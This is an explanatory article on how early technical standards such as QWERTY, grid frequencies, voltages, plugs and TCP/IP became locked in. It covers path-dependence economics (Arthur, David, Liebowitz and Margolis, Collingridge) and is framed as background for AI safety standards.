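# How early technical standards became permanent, and what that means for AI safety standards

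## How an early choice becomes hard to undo

A technical standard is an agreed specification or practice that many parties follow so that their products work together or so that others can compare them. Examples include the frequency of the mains supply and the length of an internet address. Many standards date from the first years of a technology, when a few engineers or officials picked one of several options that would have worked. Some of those choices have lasted for decades, while others have been replaced. Since 2017, companies, governments and standards bodies have been writing standards for artificial intelligence, including rules for testing whether an AI system is dangerous and for what its developer must do if it is. Economists have studied why some early choices last since the 1980s, mostly in typewriters, railways and video recorders, and their vocabulary also applies to AI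 standards.

A formal standard is one that a recognised body has adopted through a set procedure. The best-known of these bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the paired European organisations CEN and CENELEC. A de facto standard holds because most people use it, without any official body requiring it. *Multi-mode standardisation*, by Wiegmann, de Vries and Blind, treats committee work, government action and market battles as routes to a standard that may operate together on one technology.

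Users tend to gather on one standard because a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. This is called the network effect. *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* (Gandal, 2002) ties the gain in value to the total number of people who buy compatible products. A standard's installed base is the equipment, software and trained people already committed to it. The switching cost is the money and effort needed to leave one standard for another, including getting others to move too. When switching costs and network effects are both large, a market can reach lock-in, a state in which no user gains by switching alone, even if all would gain by switching together. The window is the period before lock-in when people can still choose or change the standard without much expense or effort.

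Path dependence is the broader idea that an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. As a result, choices that people made for passing reasons can long outlast those reasons, as the economic historian Douglas Puffert writes in an encyclopedia article on the subject. A path-dependent outcome need not be bad, and the main dispute in this literature has been over whether such outcomes often are.

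### QWERTY and David's three conditions

The debate began when David (1985) asked, in the six-page paper *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard still spells QWERTYUIOP when nothing in a computer's engineering requires it.

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a typewriter patent in October 1867. His typebars struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight, and jammed when the typist hit keys in quick succession. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. In March 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacture, and its mechanics finished the layout now known as QWERTY. They moved the R into the top row so that a salesman could quickly type the brand name TYPE WRITER using only that row. The machine cost $125 and sold badly. At the start of the 1880s there were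 very likely no more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

QWERTY's position did not look secure. Rival machines had no typebars, so the mechanical reason for QWERTY was disappearing. Two successful ones, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s American makers were converging on a machine with a four-row QWERTY keyboard known as "the Universal", and between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer that keyboard too.

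David attributes the lock-in to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which teachers fitted to the Remington keyboard from the start. Touch typing made the typewriter part of a larger system of machines, typists, employers and typing schools that nobody had designed as a whole. David generalized three features of this system into conditions for lock-in.

1. Its parts were interrelated. A keyboard was worth little to an office without typists who knew it, and a layout was worth little to a typist without offices that owned it.
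2. Common use brought increasing returns. Each typist who learned QWERTY made a QWERTY office cheaper to staff, and each QWERTY machine made the layout a better thing to learn.
3. Investment was costly to reverse. A typist's trained fingers were an asset that retraining would destroy.

The third condition applied more strongly to typists' skills than to the machines. Changing a machine's keyboard was getting cheaper while retraining typists was getting more expensive, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. Few employers had reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

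Costly investment alone would keep a standard in place only until the equipment wore out. Puffert points out that the other two conditions preserve a standard beyond the life of any single machine, because owners replace parts one at a time and each new part has to fit the old ones, as with railway track and trains. Gradual change then becomes impractical, and rapid change requires persuading many people to switch at once.

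David added that if buyers look ahead when they choose, a system can win merely because people expect it to, and a small lead like Remington's may be enough.

### A lead of more than twenty

The economist W. Brian Arthur, also at Stanford, modeled the mechanism in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The paper begins with an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. Drivers choose sides haphazardly at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead, the remaining drivers choose it too. Nobody could have predicted which side it would be.

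In the model, two techniques, A and B, compete for users, and nobody owns either of them. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technique becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In the version that Puffert prints, a person's preferred technique is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8, and each gains 0.1 for every person who has already adopted it.

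| Earlier adopters of the technique | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if it is the person's favourite | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Payoff if it is not | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

When *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, someone who prefers B gets 8 + 0.1*a* from A and 10 + 0.1*b* from B. A is the better choice for that person when 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, or when A leads by more than 20 people. With 80 people on A and 59 on B, for instance, they get 16 from A and 15.9 from B. Once A's lead passes 20, every new arrival chooses A whatever their taste, which widens the lead further. The same happens with B if it gets more than 20 people ahead.

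Until one side is more than 20 ahead, the lead moves up or down like a running tally of coin tosses. By the standard formula for such a tally, the average wait before either technique leads by 21 is 441 adoptions (21 × 21), though any single run may be much shorter or longer. Doubling the network effect, so that each adoption added 0.2 to the payoff instead of 0.1, would reduce the critical lead to 10 and the average wait to 121 adoptions, a little over a quarter as long.

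Arthur contrasted this with techniques that grow more expensive as more people use them, as hydroelectric power does once the good dam sites are gone. In that case, the technique that has fallen behind becomes more attractive, so the shares stay near half and half and small accidents average out. With increasing returns, accidents in the first few hundred choices determine which technique dominates.

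### What it costs to change the outcome later

In that version, A and B are equally good and people differ only in taste, so neither outcome is worse overall. Arthur also gave a case where everyone has the same tastes and one technique is better in the long run. Technique A is worth 10 + 0.1*n* to a new adopter and technique B is worth 4 + 0.3*n*, where *n* is the number of earlier adopters of that technique. The two are equal at 30 adopters, and beyond that B is worth more. At 90 adopters, B is worth 31 and A is worth 19. But the first person compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, which raises A's value to 10.1 for the next person while B's stays at 4. Everyone after that chooses A for the same reason, so B never gets any users.

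Strictly speaking, this is lock-in without path dependence, because A wins whatever order people arrive in. Arthur acknowledged this, and David later described the table as a teaching device. It is useful for showing what is lost through delay.

Suppose a government or a promoter wants people to adopt B, and pays each newcomer just enough to make B as good as A. The figures here are this reference's own calculation from Arthur's payoffs, and assume that A gains no users while the payments last. At the start A offers 10 and B offers 4, so the first newcomer needs 6. The next needs 5.7, the one after that 5.4, and so on. Once 20 people are on B, it offers 10 and can attract later users without payments. The payments total 63 units.

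If 90 people have already chosen A, a newcomer who also chooses A gets 19. The first recruit to B now needs a payment of 15, and payments have to continue for 50 people, for a total of 382.5.

| People already on A | What A offers a newcomer | Newcomers who need a subsidy | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 63 |
| 30 | 13 | 30 | 139.5 |
| 60 | 16 | 40 | 246 |
| 90 | 19 | 50 | 382.5 |

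The gap that the first payment must close has grown two and a half times, from 6 to 15. The total of all the payments has grown sixfold, because a wider gap means both larger payments and more people to pay. The 90 people on A still stay there, and moving them would cost extra.

A subsidy that is too small has no effect. If 90 people use A, offering each newcomer 10 to choose B still leaves them better off on A, so B remains without users. Arthur likewise concluded that small subsidies will not bring back an excluded technique, while large ones will move the whole market to it and drive out the technique that was winning. He thought a government with a clear favourite would do best to support it from the start, because under increasing returns "timing becomes all-important".

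### Do markets really settle on the wrong standard?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought markets rarely, if ever, get locked into a standard when a better one is available. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they criticized the literature for treating three claims of very different strength as one.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice binds people later but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life because of a youthful whim. In second-degree path dependence, a choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. People may regret the choice, and changing it is expensive, but it was not a mistake given what they knew. In third-degree path dependence, an inferior outcome persists even though people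 knew enough to avoid it, or could still correct it, at a cost below the benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis considered only the third kind a market failure, and they knew of no convincing example.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that foresight or ownership can lead adopters to B. If adopters know the payoffs in Arthur's second table and expect more than 30 adopters in total, they can see that B will be better. Where everyone's payoff depends on the final number of users, they can all choose B from the start. If most adopters know nothing, one person who does know can buy the rights to B, sell it below cost to the first users and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with two sites, A and B, each with one landowner. With 100 entrants expected, they calculate that A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on inducements and B's owner up to 2,090. The figure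 for B looks too high, because the payoffs for 100 entrants add up to 1,750, and reaching 2,090 requires counting ten more entrants at 34 each. B's owner can still outbid A's, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

The owner of B has to start subsidising early, though. In an extension of the subsidy calculation, the owner expects 100 newcomers and, once B is ahead, charges each one the full difference between B's payoff and the payoff A would have offered. An owner who starts before anyone has chosen either technique spends 63 and takes in 948. One who starts after 90 people have chosen A spends 382.5 and takes in 367.5, a small loss. So the entrepreneur who is supposed to rescue the market has the same limited time to act as everyone else, and may have to recognise the better technique before there is much evidence that it is better.

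Their favourite real case was the video recorder. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 with a one-hour tape. The rival VHS format, from the Japanese firm JVC, used a bigger cassette and so always offered more playing time at a given picture quality. The American company RCA brought out a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, and VHS outsold Beta in the United States within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to VHS. Reviews of picture quality were mixed and if anything favoured VHS, although Beta is popularly remembered as having the better picture. Beta had lost its early lead to a product that suited buyers better, and each format had an owner promoting it hard. Puffert accepts that Beta was not the better system but reports a fuller account, by Cusumano and colleagues, in which makers and distributors also backed VHS because they saw others backing it,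 so network effects contributed alongside deliberate strategy.

In a 1990 article, Liebowitz and Margolis seriously weakened David's account of QWERTY. David had repeated a claim that US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that an office could recover the cost of retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for such large gains came from dubious experiments. The experiments they trusted suggested that an office would never recover the cost of retraining, and the ergonomic studies they cited estimated Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent. They also showed that typists on other keyboards had won well-known speed contests, which undercut popular versions of the story in which a single contest settled the outcome.

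They did not, however, answer David's account of how QWERTY first won, through schools and manuals that taught touch typing on that layout alone. They argued that makers of other machines could have supplied the training, but offered no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was winning. Puffert reports a later estimate by the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman that puts QWERTY's shortfall at about 10 percent, and he grants that the cost of switching still outweighs the gain. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found that the national variants of the layout were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. The keyboard is therefore weak evidence that markets get stuck with very bad standards, but it is still a fair example of how a standard can last after the problem it solved has gone.

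### Foresight, and the meaning of "permanent"

Fifteen years after his first paper, David (2000) objected in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that the three degrees grade outcomes by their efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. He also thought that the third degree was defined so that no real case could fit it. If everyone knows of a change that would leave them all better off after all costs, including the cost of negotiating it, rational people will make it, and the situation will not last long enough for anyone to study. The definition leaves out cases where switching is prohibitively expensive today but a different first choice might have avoided that cost, which someone advising on the first choice would want to know about.

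Puffert replies that the rescue Liebowitz and Margolis describe requires somebody to know which technique will be better at scale, and with new products in untested markets usually nobody does. Suppliers may believe in A just as firmly as buyers do. Kenneth Arrow, who wrote the foreword to Arthur's collected papers, had already said that the model was meant for people who form their expectations from limited information.

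David gives examples of what pioneers missed. The Remington engineers did not imagine touch-typing manuals. Neither camp in the video recorder market foresaw the importance of film rental. The IBM engineers who rushed out a personal computer did not consider how much memory a user would need to keep several large programs open at once. All of them acted sensibly from their own point of view, but they did not foresee the larger system that others would build on their work.

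The best candidate for a true third-degree case is Britain's small, antiquated coal wagons, which stayed in use on the railways until the mid-twentieth century. Scott, cited by Puffert, estimated that modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and returned about 24 percent a year to society. People knew about the problem by 1915, when the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the wagons in print. But the collieries owned many of them, regulation protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both industries following the Second World War. Even this case is not quite settled, because Scott did not count what it would have cost to change the ownership rules sooner.

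The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that an inferior standard can survive when switching everyone to a better one costs more than it is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis decline to call that a failure, which is a reasonable position for a court or regulator reviewing an existing standard. It is much less helpful to people choosing a new standard, who may make a choice they will regret but cannot yet know is wrong. This is called second-degree path dependence.

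For David, a locked-in market can escape only through some outside force, such as a new technology or a change in the law. His example is American telecommunications, where microwave transmission in the 1950s undermined a long-standing system of regulation and eventually led to the break-up of the telephone company AT&T. A standard can sensibly be called permanent, then, if its users will not abandon it through their own separate decisions. It may last five years or a hundred and fifty, depending on when an outside force arrives.

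In the meantime, people patch the old system. David cites the repairs programmers made to old software before the year 2000, when two-digit dates threatened to fail. He observes that economists count such spending as productive investment, even though part of it is a delayed cost of an earlier decision.

### Acting early and knowing little

David's *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* (1987) argues that a government can steer a standard with modest resources only during a narrow window near the start, when it knows least about which standard deserves support. Acting before the window closes therefore means choosing with little information. David compared a government in that position to a blind giant.

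His remedy was more cautious than his critics supposed. In the 2000 paper he recommended that governments, rather than pick winners, try to keep the market from committing irreversibly until more is known, even if impatient firms would like to move sooner, and fund research in the meantime. He acknowledged that present users would go without the benefits of a common standard while they waited. How long it is worth waiting depends on how soon the missing information is likely to arrive.

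*Standards battles and public policy*, by Cabral and Kretschmer, extends Arthur's model to include a policymaker who can intervene only once, by directing some number of adoptions to one of two standards. One standard suits more people than the other, but the policymaker does not know which. A policymaker who cares only about today's users should immediately back the leader if its lead is large. One who cares only about future users should wait until the market is about to lock in, then support the standard that is behind by enough to cut the lead in half. The leader is probably the better standard, and if so it will most likely pull ahead again. If it is not, users have more time to find out.

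Such a policymaker loses nothing by waiting, because the model gives no weight to present users and assumes that intervention is free. In Arthur's second table, where intervention has a cost, that cost rises sixfold over the first 90 adoptions. A real authority has to weigh what it learns by waiting against the rising cost of intervening, and the model cannot be used to determine when the cost outweighs the benefit of learning more.

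David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had reached a similar conclusion without using economics. His 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* describes what he called the dilemma of control, now usually called the Collingridge dilemma. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the book's best-known sentence, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" and goes on to say that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to predict that cars would cause air pollution.

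Collingridge's dilemma covers more than standards, and it brings in interest groups, which Arthur's payoffs leave out. The legal article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty of changing an established technology to the groups that form around it and gain an interest in keeping it. Those groups will lobby and litigate as well as decline to switch, so a subsidy that made switching worthwhile for every user might still not be enough.

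Much of the literature cites the dilemma and stops there. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling regard this as a misreading. Collingridge also proposed ways of living with the dilemma, few of which depend on better forecasts. He wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose errors they could detect and correct, to watch for the point at which a technology was becoming entrenched, and to keep several options working so that society did not come to rely on one. He also thought that earlier decisions of the same kind could provide some of the knowledge needed to avoid large mistakes, even when little was known about the technology in hand. He favoured systems of many small units because they leave more room to change course than systems that depend on a few very large units and specialised, expensive infrastructure.

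## Electrical grids: current, frequency and voltage from the 1880s

Electricity supply began as many small, separate systems, the arrangement Collingridge thought easiest to correct. In the 1880s a company would install a generator, run wires to the surrounding streets and choose whatever current, frequency and voltage suited its machines. These choices mattered little outside the district until companies wanted to connect their systems. By then their customers owned lamps and motors that worked properly only on the local supply.

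### Direct and alternating current

Direct current flows in one direction. Alternating current reverses direction many times a second. Its frequency is the number of complete cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Thomas Edison's companies sold direct current, and from 1886 George Westinghouse's company in Pittsburgh sold alternating current.

Alternating current was better over long distances because transformers could raise its voltage, which reduces the heat lost in the wires. The power a line carries is the voltage multiplied by the current, but the heat it loses is the square of the current multiplied by the wire's resistance. At ten times the voltage, a line can carry the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Household lamps need a low voltage, so a supplier has to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again at the end. A transformer does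 this with two coils of wire on an iron core. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a voltage in the other coil in proportion to its number of turns. A steady current creates no changing field, so transformers do not work on direct current, and nobody in the 1880s had another cheap way to change its voltage.

Popular accounts attribute alternating current's victory entirely to its technical and economic advantages. The Roots of Progress' *Why AC won the Electricity Wars* argues that physics and economics doomed direct current from the start. National Geographic's *Edison and Tesla* (2016) likewise says alternating current won because it could be distributed cheaply and widely, after a struggle that included attempts to outlaw it.

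Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, describes a stalemate in the 1880s between direct current, which was cheaper in dense cities, and alternating current, which was better where customers were scattered. Direct current also ran the trolleys and most electric motors. Alternating current had no practical motor until Nikola Tesla and the Italian physicist Galileo Ferraris independently invented the induction motor. Westinghouse bought Tesla's patent in 1888 but suspended the work in 1890 for lack of money. Two European firms, AEG in Germany and Oerlikon in Switzerland, then built the first really useful induction motors. In 1891 they sent power 175 km from Lauffen to an exhibition in Frankfurt, which persuaded Westinghouse to resume work. The technical merits of alternating current therefore depended partly on who paid to improve it.

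Edison also had business reasons to oppose alternating current. David (1992), in *Heroes, herds and hysteresis in technological history*, argues that Edison's campaign was a rational response to a rival technology that upset his plan to be the sole promoter of a complete direct-current system. Delaying the rival protected the value of a business that Edison was preparing to leave. Physics World recounts that in 1892 his company's board merged it with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric and forced him out. Thomson-Houston already made alternating-current equipment, so direct current had lost its most committed backer.

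Technical merit explains why a station many miles from its customers would use alternating current, but not how cities full of direct-current equipment came to join the same system.

### The rotary converter

The largest such station was at Niagara Falls. In 1890 its promoters, the Cataract Construction Company, held a competition for ways to carry the power to customers. Suggestions included wire cables, hydraulics and compressed air, which Westinghouse himself recommended. In May 1893 the company announced that it would use polyphase alternating current, which travels in two or three circuits with staggered timing and so turns a motor smoothly. But its first customer, in 1895, was a firm that made aluminium, a process that requires direct current. In Buffalo, the nearest big city, the power mainly ran street railways, which also needed direct current.

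The rotary converter, which combines an alternating-current motor and a direct-current generator in one machine, solved this problem. Charles Bradley, an independent inventor, came up with it in 1887. According to Wise, Bradley's lawyer thought the idea too obvious to patent, but the lawyer's partner applied anyway and succeeded. Thomson-Houston acquired the patent in 1890, and it passed to General Electric. Westinghouse's engineers discovered this only after developing better versions of the machine.

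Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn used this history in *The Economics of Gateway Technologies and Network Evolution* (1988). A gateway technology is a device or program that lets incompatible systems work together, as the rotary converter did. With a converter in a substation, a city company could buy cheap power from a distant alternating-current station and keep supplying direct current to its existing customers, so it could join the new network without scrapping its old one. David and Bunn concluded that the converter helped alternating current win by making it much cheaper for direct-current districts to join.

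It also allowed those districts to survive for a long time. New York's electricity company, Consolidated Edison, ended its last direct-current service only in 2007. By then direct current had returned for very long lines, where it wastes less power, because engineers had learned to convert it at high voltage. Moglestue's *60 years of HVDC*, an article from the manufacturer ABB, describes a steady comeback over six decades.

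### Why there were so many frequencies

A generator's frequency equals its number of pairs of magnetic poles multiplied by its revolutions per second. Westinghouse's first commercial generator had eight poles and turned 2,000 times a minute, which gave 133⅓ Hz. Its rival Thomson-Houston used 125 Hz. Benjamin Lamme, Westinghouse's chief engineer, described this history in a 1918 lecture, and wrote in *Electrical Engineering Papers* (1919) that he did not know why the two firms differed.

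No frequency suited every purpose. Lamps flicker visibly if the frequency is too low, and Neidhöfer (2011), in *50-Hz frequency*, puts the minimum for lighting at about 42 Hz. Transformers become lighter and cheaper as the frequency rises, because a faster-changing magnetic field needs less iron to produce the same voltage. But high frequencies also increase the voltage lost on long transmission lines and make large, slow generators harder to build. A generator driven directly by an engine running at 80 revolutions per minute would have needed 200 poles to produce 133⅓ Hz. An induction motor runs slightly below a speed set by the supply's frequency and the motor's number of poles, so changing the frequency changes the speed of every such motor connected to the supply.

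Since few systems were connected, manufacturers chose whatever frequency suited the job. The Hungarian firm Ganz chose 5,000 reversals a minute, or 41⅔ Hz, and its Italian customers used that frequency for decades. Neidhöfer reports that the Swiss firm Brown Boveri supplied power stations with generators running at frequencies including 38.6, 40, 45.3, 46, 47.5, 48, 50 and 65.3 Hz. In 1914 the centre of London had 41 generating stations, which belonged to 31 systems and ran at eight frequencies.

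### How America came to 60 Hz

By about 1890 Westinghouse's engineers wanted a frequency low enough for generators coupled directly to steam engines. One of the engineers, Lewis Stillwell, compared expected engine speeds with the needs of transformers and arc lamps, and chose 7,200 reversals a minute, or 60 Hz. Lamme dates the decision to 1889 or 1890, while Owen (1997), in *The origins of 60-Hz as a power frequency*, dates it to 1891 and also credits Lamme and their colleague Charles Scott. Motors played no part in the choice at first, because the early 60 Hz systems could not run induction motors.

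The Niagara power plant nearly set a different standard. Its turbines had to turn 250 times a minute, so the eight-pole generator designed by George Forbes, the promoters' consulting engineer, would have produced 16⅔ Hz. Westinghouse proposed 16 poles and 33⅓ Hz, and showed that lamps flickered badly at Forbes's frequency. Somebody then suggested a compromise of 12 poles, which produced 25 Hz. It suited rotary converters very well and became the preferred frequency for large stations, especially those supplying direct-current districts. Engineers pitied companies already committed to 60 Hz.

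That pity was justified at the time. A rotary converter has a commutator, a ring of copper bars on which brushes collect the direct current. At 4,500 feet a minute, the surface speed engineers then considered safe, a 60 Hz machine had only 7.5 inches between the neutral points where brushes could sit, compared with 18 inches at 25 Hz. About 36 bars fitted in that space. On a 600-volt machine, neighbouring bars differed by nearly 17 volts on average and by much more at the peak, so the current could flash from one to the next. Manufacturers eventually ran the commutators 20 to 25 percent faster, which made room for more bars, but they trusted the new machines only after two or three years of endurance tests.

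Other changes favoured 60 Hz. Steam turbines, which work best at high speed, replaced slow engines in the early 1900s. A generator must have at least two poles, so a 25 Hz generator cannot turn faster than 1,500 times a minute, whereas a 60 Hz one can reach 3,600. Motors for 60 Hz came in a wider choice of speeds. As power companies grew, even steel mills, which had standardised on 25 Hz because it suited very slow motors, began buying from them for convenience.

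General Electric tried to replace both 25 Hz and 60 Hz with 40 Hz, which would have handled lamps, motors and converters tolerably well. Lamme thought that 40 Hz "probably missed success due to being just a little too late", since 25 Hz had become too firmly established and engineers preferred to work on improving 60 Hz. This is good evidence that an installed base can shut out a newcomer. But an installed base was not enough to keep 25 Hz in place. It had the lead, the most famous power station in the country and the better converters, and it still lost as the machinery for 60 Hz improved. Lamme, who had spent years improving that machinery, attributed the contest to conditions of service rather than rivalry between manufacturers.

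Connected stations also had to keep precisely to 60 Hz. In 1915 the inventor Henry Warren found that an electric clock running on Boston's supply lost 10 to 15 minutes a day because the supply was about half a cycle per second too slow. The following year he installed a master clock in the power station, with one hand driven by a pendulum and the other by the station's current, so operators could keep the two hands together. IEEE Spectrum reports that until the late 1940s such clocks regulated more than 95 percent of American lines.

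### How Europe came to 50 Hz

Owen dates AEG's choice of 50 Hz to 1891 as well. In Neidhöfer's more detailed account, Oerlikon adopted 50 Hz first. The two firms had agreed on about 40 Hz, and the Lauffen generator ran at 40 Hz. For a new power station at Hochfelden in Switzerland, Oerlikon reused the Lauffen design but ran it at 187.5 revolutions a minute instead of 150, which raised the frequency to 50 Hz. It then made 50 Hz standard for its products. AEG's leading engineer, Michael von Dolivo-Dobrowolsky, had preferred 30 to 40 Hz for motors.

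In 1896 AEG's general manager, Emil Rathenau, chose 50 Hz for the large hydroelectric station at Rheinfelden on the Rhine, as the best compromise between limiting transmission losses and suiting motors and lamps. AEG also spread 50 Hz by building town power stations across Germany at that frequency. By about 1900, 50 Hz was a de facto standard in much of continental Europe.

The German engineers' association was slow to set a standard frequency. In 1902 it recommended 25 or 50 Hz, and only in an annex, because its committee did not want to interfere with manufacturers. It recommended 50 Hz alone from 1914 and declared it the standard in 1930.

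Neidhöfer found no confirmation that Europeans chose 50 Hz because it fits a metric series of preferred numbers, as some writers have suggested. Neither 50 nor 60 Hz was much better than the other. Lamme thought that a combination of 50 and 25 Hz might have served America slightly better than 60 and 25, since converting between two frequencies is easier when one is double the other, but he expected the general advantage to be small.

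### Japan's two halves

Japan bought generators from both sides of this divide. In 1896 the Tokyo Electric Light Company installed six generators from AEG, which ran at 50 Hz. Osaka's power company chose 60 Hz generators from General Electric. Histories usually date that purchase to 1897, although Neidhöfer says American machines arrived before the German ones. Each firm was equipping one city and had no reason to consult the other.

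The first generator purchases only partly determined where Japan's 50 Hz and 60 Hz areas would meet. In 1897 the Keage station in Kyoto bought 50 Hz generators from Siemens, yet Kyoto is now in the 60 Hz area. Neighbouring systems gradually joined one of two large networks, until eastern Japan used 50 Hz and western Japan 60 Hz, with the border near Mount Fuji.

Power can cross that border only through converter stations, which turn it into direct current and then into alternating current of the other frequency. The first opened at Sakuma in 1965 with a capacity of 0.3 gigawatts (GW). When the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and many other power stations, the converters' combined capacity was about 1 GW. Three days later, Tokyo's power company expected demand of about 41 GW and could supply about 31 GW. Western Japan had spare generating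 capacity, but the converters could carry only about a tenth of the shortfall, and the company imposed rolling blackouts.

Japan has since enlarged the converters instead of unifying the grid. Capacity reached 1.2 GW in 2013 and 2.1 GW in 2021, and the operators plan to reach 3 GW by March 2028. A 2012 government study estimated that moving to one frequency would cost about 10 trillion yen for the utilities' equipment alone, not counting customers' equipment. Converters are much cheaper, but they limit how much power the two halves of the grid can share, and that limit goes unnoticed until a disaster.

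### Places that changed frequency

Systems on minority frequencies in Europe were mostly isolated. The German town of Heilbronn, supplied from Lauffen at 40 Hz since 1892, ran separately from its neighbours until 1925. Geneva's 46 Hz station ran in isolation until it closed in 1943. Large regions did convert, usually because one organisation could order the change and spread the cost.

In Britain, the Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 created the Central Electricity Board to build a national grid at 50 Hz. One of the largest systems to change was the 40 Hz system that the engineer Charles Merz had designed for north-east England. The Act spread the cost of conversion through a levy on electricity undertakings throughout the country, so supply companies in the converted areas did not bear it alone. This dealt with the problem that a region gains little by converting first. Conversion was still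 slow, and Neidhöfer dates full adoption to after the Second World War.

Southern California used 50 Hz because General Electric installed an early 50 Hz system there in the 1890s. Most of the region's 50 Hz plants stayed at that frequency until the utility Southern California Edison completed its conversion to 60 Hz in 1948. The change affected customers' clocks, since a clock built for 50 Hz gains 12 minutes every hour on a 60 Hz supply. Motors also ran about a fifth faster, which could overload pumps and fans.

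Ontario built its early electrical system around 25 Hz power from Niagara. The public utility, Ontario Hydro, converted the southern part of the province to 60 Hz between 1949 and 1959 at a cost of about C$350 million, which it recovered through its rates. Crews went from district to district, replacing or rebuilding the motors in washing machines, refrigerators and factory equipment. Some industrial customers near Niagara kept using 25 Hz power for another half century.

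Ontario converted more than fifty years after the original choice, so age alone did not make the standard irreversible. The utility was a public monopoly that could pay for its customers' appliances, and households owned far fewer appliances then than they do now.

### Voltages and plugs

Household voltage split in a similar way. Edison's lamps worked at about 110 volts, and North America stayed close to that figure. In 1899 Berlin's electricity company changed its supply to 220 volts, which let the same wires deliver twice the power at the same current. The company used the money it saved on copper to convert its customers' equipment. Other German and European companies followed. Britain later used 240 volts, and in the 1980s and 1990s European standards bodies set a nominal 230 volts with a tolerance wide enough to include both, so hardly anyone had to replace anything.

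Plugs have no such tolerance, since a pin either fits a socket or does not. Countries adopted their own designs as household appliances spread, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began discussing a common plug only in the 1930s. The war interrupted the work, and the IEC published a design for a world plug in 1986, when billions of sockets were already installed. European standards bodies tried to agree on a single plug in the early 1990s and gave up. The European Commission later estimated that replacing Europe's plugs and sockets would cost about €100 billion. Travellers can buy an adapter for a few euros, so governments are under little pressure to pay for a replacement.

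South Africa and Brazil based national standards on the 1986 design. Brazil had a mixture of American and European sockets and no dominant design of its own to defend. Brazil changed the thickness of the pins, so the two countries' plugs are not identical.

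## Internet protocols: the choice of TCP/IP and the attempts to repair it, 1969–2026

The designers of the internet set out from the start to join separate systems whose owners had made different technical choices, something electricity companies attempted only after decades of growth. They used two protocols, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) and the Internet Protocol (IP), usually written together as TCP/IP. The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for the work in the 1970s.

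Computers send data over the internet in packets, small blocks that each carry the address of their destination. IP defines the format of that address and how routers, the machines that connect networks, pass packets toward it. IP does not guarantee delivery, so packets may go missing or arrive out of order. TCP corrects for this on the two computers at either end. The sender numbers the data, the receiver acknowledges what arrives, and the sender resends whatever the receiver has not acknowledged. TCP also slows the sender down when the receiver cannot keep up.

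### The first protocol and its replacement

ARPA's first network, the ARPANET, linked four computers by the end of 1969. A group made up largely of graduate students finished the network's first common protocol, the Network Control Protocol (NCP), in December 1970. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues (1997) explain in *A Brief History of the Internet* that NCP could reach only machines attached to the ARPANET. It also could not recover lost packets, because its designers expected a single, reliable network. But ARPA was also building radio and satellite networks, where losses were common.

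In the spring of 1973 Robert Kahn of ARPA asked Vint Cerf, then at Stanford University, to help him design a protocol that could cross all of these networks. Kahn's rule was that no network should have to change internally to join. Routers, a gateway technology like the rotary converter, would connect the networks. Cerf and Kahn published their design in May 1974, and teams at Stanford, University College London and the engineering firm BBN each wrote software for it.

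The design was originally a single protocol, TCP, which retransmitted every lost packet. That suited files but not speech, since a fragment of a conversation is useless if it arrives late. According to *How the Internet Came to Be* (Cerf, 1993), Danny Cohen, who was experimenting with speech over the network, argued for a service without retransmission. The designers therefore moved addressing and forwarding into IP and left reliable delivery to TCP. They added a third protocol, the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), so that programs could use IP without TCP.

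### Thirty-two bits

An IP address is a binary number in the header at the front of each packet. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible addresses, so 32 bits allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion. *IPv4 address length technical design* quotes Cerf as saying that he and Kahn had expected perhaps two national networks in each of 128 countries. Eight bits could number those 256 networks, and the other 24 allowed about 16 million computers on each, at a time when a computer was a large, expensive machine that many people shared.

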